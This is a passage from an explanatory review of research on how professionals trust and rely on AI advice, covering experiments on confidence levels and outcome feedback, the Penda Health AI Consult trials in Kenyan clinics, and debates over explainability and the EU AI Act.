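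Kim and colleagues' own experiment tested a milder interruption. Fifty pharmacists checked bottles as in the earlier study, but in one part the AI gave no advice unless it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision, and then prompted them to confirm or change it. This takes less of the pharmacist's attention, but it cannot catch a mistake that both the pharmacist and the AI make. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct approval, the pharmacists' trust fell about 2 points further on a 100-point scale than when they had seen the same kind of mistaken advice from the start. Kim and colleagues measured trust rather than accuracy, so the result does not show whether the challenges made dispensing safer.

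Senior staff may object most. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that AI advice given after a diagnosis invites a direct comparison between the expert and the AI. If the AI disagrees, an expert whose standing depends on independent judgement can feel threatened.

Miller's evaluative AI avoids that confrontation by offering evidence instead of a recommendation. In experiments by Le and colleagues, people decided more accurately with it than with an explanation alone. Gajos and Mamykina also left out the recommendation in one condition of an experiment summarised by Lester and colleagues. AI help made people's decisions more accurate whether they saw a recommendation and explanation before deciding, saw both afterwards, or saw only the explanation. But only those who saw the explanation alone also learned something about the task, presumably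 because they had to work out the answer themselves.

More thinking does not guarantee better answers. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six designs with 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetics. Overall, people switched to the AI's answer in 42% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 46% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They therefore recognised right advice no better than if they had accepted it at random.

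Confidence levels improved accuracy in this experiment. Questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did not, and Chen and colleagues suspect the questions took too much effort. One kind of explanation also helped, but it is described as written in the paper's summary and as visual in its results section. Only 18 people used each design, and the analysis measured improvement within each group without comparing the groups.

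### Are these features better than explanations?

The table shows who took part in the main experiments and how each feature compared with explanations.

| Feature | Participants | Comparison with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | Radiologists, pharmacists, lay volunteers | Mixed results, from lay volunteers |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Physicians | Not part of the trial |
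| Sets of answers | Lay volunteers | Not part of the experiment |
| Changing the inputs | Lay volunteers | Better understanding than static explanations, little gain in accuracy |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Lay volunteers | Not part of the experiment, which used confidence levels for comparison |
| Own answer first | Physicians, veterinary radiologists, lay volunteers | Less overreliance, in lay volunteers |
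| Evidence for and against | Lay volunteers | More accurate decisions |

Confidence levels have the broadest evidence, but they don't always work better than explanations. Adding explanations to confidence levels made little difference in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but written arguments worked much better than probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' study using LSAT questions. People can use a probability to decide how carefully to check advice, but it doesn't show them what to check.

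The physicians' trial is the strongest evidence that a practical feature can protect professionals from wrong advice. No group in the trial saw explanations instead of traffic lights, so the results don't show whether a hospital should choose the lights over explanations. A hospital could also use both, with a red light prompting the physician to check and a source or argument giving them something to check.

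## How does trust in a system build up over time?

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, with a system the participants have never used. Professionals may use the same system for years and see it succeed and fail many times. Kott and colleagues expected trust to come mainly from this kind of experience.

### Stated and observed accuracy

New users often know a system's accuracy only from its supplier. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much a stated accuracy figure matters once people have seen the system at work. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The workers answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of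 the time in earlier tests, and told others nothing. After 20 predictions, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then made 20 more predictions.

Every group saw the same predictions, so differences in trust between groups could only come from the model's stated accuracy. At first, stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, but this fell to 1.4% after they had seen the model's score. In a second experiment, the model got only 55% right in the first half, and people then showed no clear difference in trust between a stated accuracy of 90% and one of 60%. A third experiment varied the model's score in the first half, and people's later willingness to follow the model depended on that score regardless of its stated accuracy.

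Twenty cases are a small sample, however, and a model that gets 16 right could have a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people, so participants had good reason to keep giving them some weight. A hospital has less reason to give weight to a supplier's figures if its patients differ from those in the supplier's tests.

Merely stating an accuracy figure can also raise trust in a system. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trying to detect deception trusted a model more when they saw an accuracy figure, even one of 50%. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency. However, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy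 easier to understand without improving how people relied on the system.

### Learning from outcomes

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared experience with explanations directly. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples would go on a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's estimates. Some learned after each couple what had actually happened, and some got both. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

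Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that a model's accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of its explanations did.

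The extra trust did little to improve accuracy. Outcome feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and had no clear effect in the other. Feedback also made people's reactions to the AI's advice more extreme. The share of estimates that went further than the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the AI and done worse as a result often went against it afterwards. This is an overreaction, because even when an AI correctly puts the chance of a second date at 70%, there is no second date in three cases out of ten. Going further than the AI was not always a mistake, though, because on average people's estimates kept improving up to a weight of about 2 on its advice.

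*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, reanalyzes Vaccaro and colleagues' studies to estimate when feedback also improves decisions. Participants were told the outcomes in only ten of the 74 studies. In studies with explanations but no outcomes, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and outcomes, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

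A plausible reason is that people learn how to read explanations by seeing outcomes. A doctor who learns the final diagnosis in 50 cases may notice that a pneumonia warning based mainly on age is usually wrong. But only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of its studies assigned feedback at random. Ahn and colleagues did, and found no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together. Their participants had only a dozen couples to learn from, so a longer experiment might have a different result.

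### Why professionals seldom get this feedback

Participants in a speed-dating experiment can learn the outcome within seconds, but a radiologist who follows an AI's advice to dismiss a faint shadow may not learn for years whether it was cancer, and may have forgotten the case by then.

Serious mistakes may also be too rare for one person to notice. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice once in every 200 cases. A doctor who uses it for 100 patients has a 61% chance of never receiving such advice. If the doctor learns what happened to only a quarter of those patients, the chance of never finding out about a dangerous mistake rises to 88%.

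The decision itself can change or hide the outcome. When an alert warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the alert looks like a false alarm. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose an AI recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applicants, the bank follows all of its advice, and 665 of the 700 borrowers repay. The AI appears to be 95% accurate. If half of the rejected applicants would also have repaid, its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants is 81.5%.

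In some fields, nobody records an independent right answer. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that suggests which of four treatments a patient should have. Its developers trained and tested it on the treatments psychologists at a clinic had chosen. Its balanced accuracy of 79% therefore measures how well it reproduces the psychologists' choices, and another treatment might have helped some of those patients more.

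### When a good record makes people careless

Giving people plenty of accurate information about a system can still have a bad effect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a software job that required mathematical ability. Each reviewed 44 applications, built from survey data on real people whose mathematical ability had been measured. Some recruiters had no AI, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with it on eight applications, receiving feedback, before reviewing the 32 that counted.

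Recruiters with the 85% AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI. They also spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect.

Dell'Acqua's model, like Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, assumes that people make an effort only when they expect it to be worthwhile. In a simple version with invented numbers, recruiters who review carefully are right 90% of the time, and they think a review is worth the effort if it adds at least 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a review adds 15 points, so they do it and are right 90% of the time. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a review adds only 5 points, so they accept the AI's answer and are right 85% of the time.

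These recruiters knew their AI's true accuracy, so they did not overestimate it. Even well-calibrated trust can therefore lead to worse decisions if it makes people stop checking. Dell'Acqua concludes that employers may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI, but they could also make checking easier or reward it more. The recruiters could earn a bonus of at most $20 for accuracy, whereas doctors have stronger reasons to be careful but less time.

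### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence from everyday work concerns AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often no specialist to consult. In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and that clinicians' confidence in the tool grew over time. It also warns that clinicians tend not to use tools they have to ask for when they are overconfident, which may be when they need help most.

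Penda therefore redesigned the tool to run in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

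- Green means that the model has no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The clinician always makes the decision. After a red alert about an antibiotic, for example, they can remove the drug or leave the prescription as it is.

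From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

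OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement about what counted as an error was only modestly better than chance. The blinding makes it unlikely that these disagreements favoured either group, but the exact error rates are uncertain.

### What active deployment added

At first, many clinicians ignored the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last response on some part of the visit was red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. Both groups started at 35% to 40%, so seeing the alerts initially made little difference.

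Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others individually. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The table shows the reduction in errors before and after active deployment began.

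| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much. During the first month, Penda also made the software faster and adjusted when it raised alerts, and clinicians had more practice by the second period. No group used the improved tool without coaching.

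The left-in-red rate also has a weakness as a target, because it counts every unresolved alert as a failure, even when the AI is wrong. The physicians judged that only 46% of the visits left in red for diagnosis contained a diagnostic error. Clinicians who leave a mistaken alert unresolved may be relying on the AI appropriately. Green does not rule out an error either. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of the visits that ended in green for diagnosis and a treatment error in 34% of those that ended in green for treatment.

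Clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid alerts. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group changed little. AI Consult gave clinicians the fast, regular feedback that medical work usually lacks. But because this feedback came from the AI rather than from patients, they could learn what triggered alerts without learning whether the alerts were right.

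### Better decisions without clearly better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Of the officers, 52 had AI Consult. The main outcome was the number of patients with treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that did not go away.

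Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, so differences between clinics could distort these totals. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

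Decision quality did improve. When experts compared the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds that they agreed with the recorded diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with AI. The result for treatment plans was similar. Some of this gain may reflect better record-keeping, because the experts judged the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to complete them. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition.

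The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Underreliance seems to have been common even with a tool that clinicians liked and that gave mostly good advice.

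A tool can improve decisions without a visible effect on patients because most wrong decisions in primary care do no lasting harm. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many of these patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. If AI prevented 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 patients, roughly the figure in the 2025 study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, failures would fall by about three per 1,000. The trial's estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so it could not distinguish a benefit of that size from none. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

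No clinician could notice such a small difference from their own work. Yet in the 2025 study, every survey respondent who had the tool said it had improved the care they gave. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case that could build such confidence. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says it is rarely wrong. That case gives her good reason to read the next alert, but it can't show how often the tool prevents harm overall.

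### Trust before there is a track record

Someone has to decide to use a new system before it has any local track record. Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online therapy service. In sessions of up to an hour, the psychologists tried the treatment model on four invented patients. They saw the probability of each treatment, the model's uncertainty about those probabilities, and which questionnaire scores counted for and against its suggestion.

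Kelly and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that matches the user's own, and extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of performance. The psychologists first asked whether the tool would be useful, then tried to make sense of its reasoning, considered the risks, and decided where they would rely on it. Explanations in familiar clinical terms helped them through these stages, but they were willing to use the tool only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance.

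This suggests that explanations matter most at the beginning, and the Australian intensive care staff also expected to need them less once a tool had proved reliable. But the Danish psychologists were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody followed them over months of real use. The model had also learned from choices at their own clinic, so its reasoning was likely to look familiar to them whether or not those choices were the best.

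### Checking, training and joint development

A hospital can collect outcomes that its individual doctors never see and use them to check a system on its own patients, which is called local validation. It can start safely by running the software in silent mode, as Penda did, so that the software records its advice without showing it. Staff can then compare the advice with final diagnoses before anyone depends on it. Hiding the alerts also keeps them from changing the outcomes they predict.

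How much a safety check can show depends on its size and on how reviewers judge harm. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3% of cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits involving the same version and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Of these, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. If the true rate was near 7.8%, chance alone would almost never produce an audit of 99 cases with no harmful advice. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, so a hospital should define harm before looking at the results and have people outside the project judge the cases.

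Training needs the same attention to wrong advice. Penda's coaching used cases from the clinicians' own work and continued for weeks. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a general 20-hour course, which did not protect them from planted errors. But Penda mainly encouraged clinicians to act on alerts, and its published results do not show whether coaching made them better at rejecting bad ones. Trainers could include cases with wrong advice and measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, as RAIR and RSR do.

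Users can also improve a system while developers are still building it. Penda first planned to run the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Clinicians' comments also helped stop the tool from suggesting tests that the clinics could not perform. In *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues recommend this kind of joint development for AI in the environmental sciences, partly because trust depends on the setting and changes over time.

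Involving users in a system's development may not increase their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system's mistakes trusted it less than people who did not, whether or not its accuracy improved. Looking closely for errors may have made them more aware of the errors, which could be an advantage with a high-risk system.

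A track record also applies to a particular version of a system. Penda designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace with another model. A newer model would probably give better advice on average, but it might make mistakes that clinicians haven't learned to expect. Before switching, Penda could run the new model alongside the old one without showing clinicians its advice, and review the cases where the two models' advice differs.

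## Can it be right to use a system that nobody can explain?

Nobody can trace how GPT-4o arrives at a red alert about a prescription, yet Penda's clinicians made fewer errors when they saw its alerts. Some philosophers think results like these justify using an opaque system. Others think that a hospital, court or bank owes people an explanation however good its results are. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question in medicine and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

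### The argument from accuracy

Many of those papers respond to an argument that the philosopher Alex John London published in 2019. Its premises are:

1. Doctors have a duty to prevent avoidable harm to patients.
2. Less accurate systems cause avoidable harm, because they miss more diseases and send more healthy people for tests.
3. Medicine often lacks the causal knowledge that a good explanation would need, and doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons.

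London concludes that, where this knowledge is lacking, hospitals should not give up accuracy to get explanations. One of his examples is lithium, which doctors have prescribed for decades because it stabilises mood, although nobody is certain how. If good test results can justify using lithium, they should be able to justify using an opaque AI.

Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who reply that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals better than AI trial results do. During development, one AI detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Explaining a patient's result would not have fixed that problem. Blackman and Veerapen answer that hospitals can spot such weaknesses if developers are open about how they trained and tested a system.

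A model for pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma than for the others. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

London's remedy is to use a system only for the exact task people have tested it on, which here is predicting deaths under the usual care. Somebody still has to notice that choosing whom to send home is a different task. An accuracy score would not have alerted them, because the predictions were right, but seeing that the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma might have.

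### Reliability instead of explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanations can justify trust. A doctor who relies on a heat map must believe that it shows what the network did, but the method that drew the map is also an algorithm that the doctor can't follow. Using another method to justify the map would raise the same question about that method.

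They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, doctors can justifiably believe a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether the results depend on incidental features of the model.
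- Track record: they look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

Reliability requires more than a good test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well in tests, it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that faces are a poor guide to criminality. Reliability also depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

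Durán and Jongsma's objection to heat maps applies to post hoc explanations in general, but not to models that are interpretable by design. A doctor who adds up a six-item risk score by hand can see where the total came from without a second method. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as further evidence of reliability and at one point call it necessary, which seems to conflict with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

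Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a system correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction, so they need to discuss which risk matters more. Durán and Jongsma therefore want systems to rank several suitable treatments, which doctors would then discuss with patients.

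### Reaching the same goals by other means

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether opacity is as important a problem as most people think. She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach without it. Buijsman describes three of these goals and Krishnan's alternatives to interpretability. The last column shows what each alternative can miss.

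| Goal | Krishnan's alternative | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying belief in the output | Evidence that the system is reliable | Cases unlike those in the tests |
| Preventing discrimination | Comparing outcomes between groups and correcting unfair differences | Why the system refused one particular person |
| Combining the output with human judgement | Knowing which features the system considered | Whether the system used those features sensibly |

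Krishnan also argues that explaining how a network produced an output may not justify that output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison to a person who is asked for their reasons and instead describes how their neurons are firing. A doctor who wants to know whether a scan is necessary needs medical reasons, and a perfect record of the network's calculations might not contain any.

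Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise thinks opacity matters only if it interferes with some other purpose. He names two: making sure that a model works on new patients, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Local validation can test the first directly. The second is harder because a clinician has to judge each piece of advice as it arrives.

### Rudin's case for simple models

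Rudin thinks people rarely have to choose between accuracy and understanding in high-stakes decisions, because developers can often build a model that is interpretable by design and just as accurate as a black box. She also argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model did would be the model itself. If developers can build an equally accurate interpretable model, a court or hospital gains nothing by accepting a black box and an imperfect explanation of it.

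Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. She reports that it predicts about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and whose formula is secret. A defendant can check their age and criminal record against the three rules, whereas with a secret formula they may never learn that a clerk's typing error raised their score.

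This comparison shows that a secret formula need not be more accurate than a simple one, but not that either is accurate enough to help decide whether someone goes to prison.

Rudin calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Later evidence mostly supports her. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. In the melanoma experiment, a system restricted to features that dermatologists recognise did as well as an ordinary neural network.

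Even without a general pattern, some tasks may still have no good simple model. The three-rule model uses a few facts that already have names, such as age. An X-ray, however, consists of pixels that mean nothing individually, and nobody has a scoring rule that can answer a doctor's free-text questions as a large language model does. For such tasks, refusing to use black boxes may mean accepting less accuracy or doing without AI.

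A more accurate model may not lead to better decisions. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If they ignore the black box, its extra accuracy does little to help patients.

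The earlier formula for assisted accuracy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and can choose between an opaque AI that is right 90% of the time and an interpretable one that is right 85% of the time. As before, errors are independent and the doctor never changes an answer that the AI shares. To keep things simple, let RAIR and RSR both equal *r*:

Accuracy with the opaque AI = 0.630 + 0.34*r*

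Accuracy with the interpretable AI = 0.595 + 0.36*r*

If *r* is 0.5 for the opaque AI, the doctor is right 80% of the time with its help. With the interpretable AI, the doctor is right 77.5% of the time if *r* is also 0.5, 80% if *r* is about 0.57, and 84.7% if *r* is 0.7. A small improvement in judging advice can therefore make up for a five-point loss in the AI's accuracy. But being able to read a model does not ensure that improvement. In the experiment that Ghassemi cited, people who could see a model's formula caught fewer of its obvious errors.

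### When an accurate AI leads to worse decisions

Buijsman argues against London and other defenders of opaque systems that if outcomes are what matter, people should judge the final decisions rather than the AI's output. An accurate AI can fail to improve those decisions because people oversee it badly, and because nobody can correct its mistakes without knowing the reasons for them.

His evidence that people oversee AI poorly comes partly from Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did worse with the more accurate AI, and from Yin and colleagues' finding that stated accuracy affects how far people follow a model. He also cites a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 improved their performance at inventing new products by 40% but made their answers to a business problem 23% worse. Consultants briefly trained to use GPT-4 did even worse, scoring 29% below those without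 AI, compared with 16% for the untrained. Newer models might solve that problem easily, but they will make mistakes on others.

Another of Buijsman's examples is less convincing. He reports that people in a study by Schemmer and colleagues spotted fake hotel reviews 55.5% of the time alone and only 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time. He attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72% of disagreements. That alone can't explain the drop, because the AI was so much more accurate that switching to its answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have raised people's accuracy by about 8.5 points. The two scores may come from different groups of people.

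Bad oversight also doesn't by itself show that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that explanations such as factor rankings and counterfactuals have made little difference to how well people use AI. But he argues that they never gave people real understanding, because those who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do next. The experiments therefore can't show what real understanding would achieve.

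That is a fair reading of the studies, but it could make his claim impossible to disprove, since anyone can say that an unhelpful explanation wasn't a real one. Researchers could avoid this by first testing whether people can predict a system's outputs, and then checking whether those who succeed also reject more of its mistakes.

The direct evidence for Buijsman's view comes from explanations that make checking easier, such as the highlighted paths through the maze, and from a 2024 study by Spatola. In the study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave others explanations as well. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, even after it began making more mistakes.

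Explanations can also help after a decision. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the cause was easy to guess from the moon's colour and shape. The causes of most errors are harder to guess. If a hospital knows only that its system missed a tumour, it may not be able to tell whether the scanner, the training data or the patient's unusual anatomy was responsible. The system's developers can retrain it with more data, but they can't be sure the new data address the cause.

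### What institutions owe the people they decide about

Other arguments for explanations would hold even if a system made every decision correctly. Buijsman discusses several, which start from the interests of patients, borrowers and defendants rather than from the professional's trust in the AI:

- Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They need explanations to work out how to pursue their goals under an institution's rules, and to hold someone to account when it treats them wrongly.
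- Vaassen (2022) argues from autonomy. People can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't understand the decisions that limit their options.
- Lazar (2024) argues from political legitimacy. Institutions that use AI gain power over people, and in a democracy they have to justify how they use that power, even when they use it for good ends.

All three assume that people should have some control over decisions that seriously affect them, and that they lose this control when they can't find out the reasons. If the bank's software refused the 62-year-old a loan because it treated a missing pension record as zero income, showing her the data is enough, because she can send the record. But if it had the record and gave pensions less weight than wages, the data will look correct to her. She needs to know how the software weighed them before she can argue that a pension is the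 safer income.

A bank could instead publish general information about the system, such as its purpose, accuracy, known biases and procedures for human oversight. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to the system as a whole, but not challenge a mistake in their own case. Recourse would help the applicant plan, but might not reveal the main reason for the refusal.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people can contest decisions and plan around them better when an algorithm helps them understand why its decision is correct than when it reveals its inner workings. Their argument fits Krishnan's point about neurons, and such a justification would often give the applicant what she needs. But a sound justification may not be the actual reason for the decision. Suppose the software refused her because of her age, and her debts were also high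 enough to justify a refusal. A letter citing her debts would give a sound reason for the refusal and conceal the discrimination.

People can also hide their reasons, and Lipton noted that human explanations are post hoc too. But a manager or a court can make a loan officer defend a decision, and can overturn it if the reasons are poor. They have less to question when the decision comes from an opaque system, unless an officer takes responsibility for giving their own reasons.

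These arguments apply when an institution makes a decision about a person, but they are much weaker when software blocks a cyberattack, since the attacker has no claim to an explanation.

### Explaining the decision rather than the AI

Buijsman doesn't think current technology can provide the explanations these arguments call for. He sees some promise in research at Anthropic that isolates the parts of a neural network behind particular outputs, because developers can then change those parts directly. But the parts interact, so changing them can have unintended effects. Evidence on language models also supports his view, because the reasons they write often leave out what influenced their answers.

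A strict requirement to explain the AI would therefore rule out opaque systems in high-risk settings altogether. Buijsman proposes a weaker one, that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI. This gives institutions a strong reason to avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as "refuse this loan", and to give AI a different role. He offers three examples:

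- **Sepsis:** the AI suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results.
- **Breast screening:** a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and the woman has further tests if either of them suspects cancer.
- **Insurance:** the AI pays straightforward claims automatically. Employees decide the rest without seeing any advice from it.

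In each case a person can give reasons for the outcome that matters most. But those reasons leave out the AI's influence on who reaches that point. In the screening example, a woman might be called back because of the AI alone, after the radiologist saw nothing wrong. She may face weeks of worry and a biopsy, and nobody can tell her what the AI found. In the sepsis example, doctors can explain a diagnosis from the tests they ran, but they may not think of a test that the AI failed to suggest. Buijsman acknowledges that his solution depends partly on doctors remaining good at choosing tests.

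The process in the insurance example can even hide discrimination. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 equally sound claims. The AI immediately pays 800 from one group and 600 from the other, and employees review the rest. They reject 30% of the claims they review, which is 60 from the first group and 120 from the second. Employees can explain each rejection, but none of their explanations would show that the AI sent them twice as many claims from the second group. Comparing outcomes between the groups, as Krishnan recommends, would reveal the disparity.

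Buijsman's proposal would also discourage some systems that work well. He concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite poor oversight, there is no reason based on outcomes to replace it with a less accurate but explainable process. AI Consult is a borderline case, because its suggested action can be very close to the final decision. But Penda's clinicians write their own diagnosis or prescription before the software comments on it, so they should usually be able to explain their decisions.

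### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act permits opaque systems in high-risk decisions but attaches conditions. Its high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Purely military systems fall outside the Act. Three of its articles bear most directly on explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
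- Article 14 requires systems to allow effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
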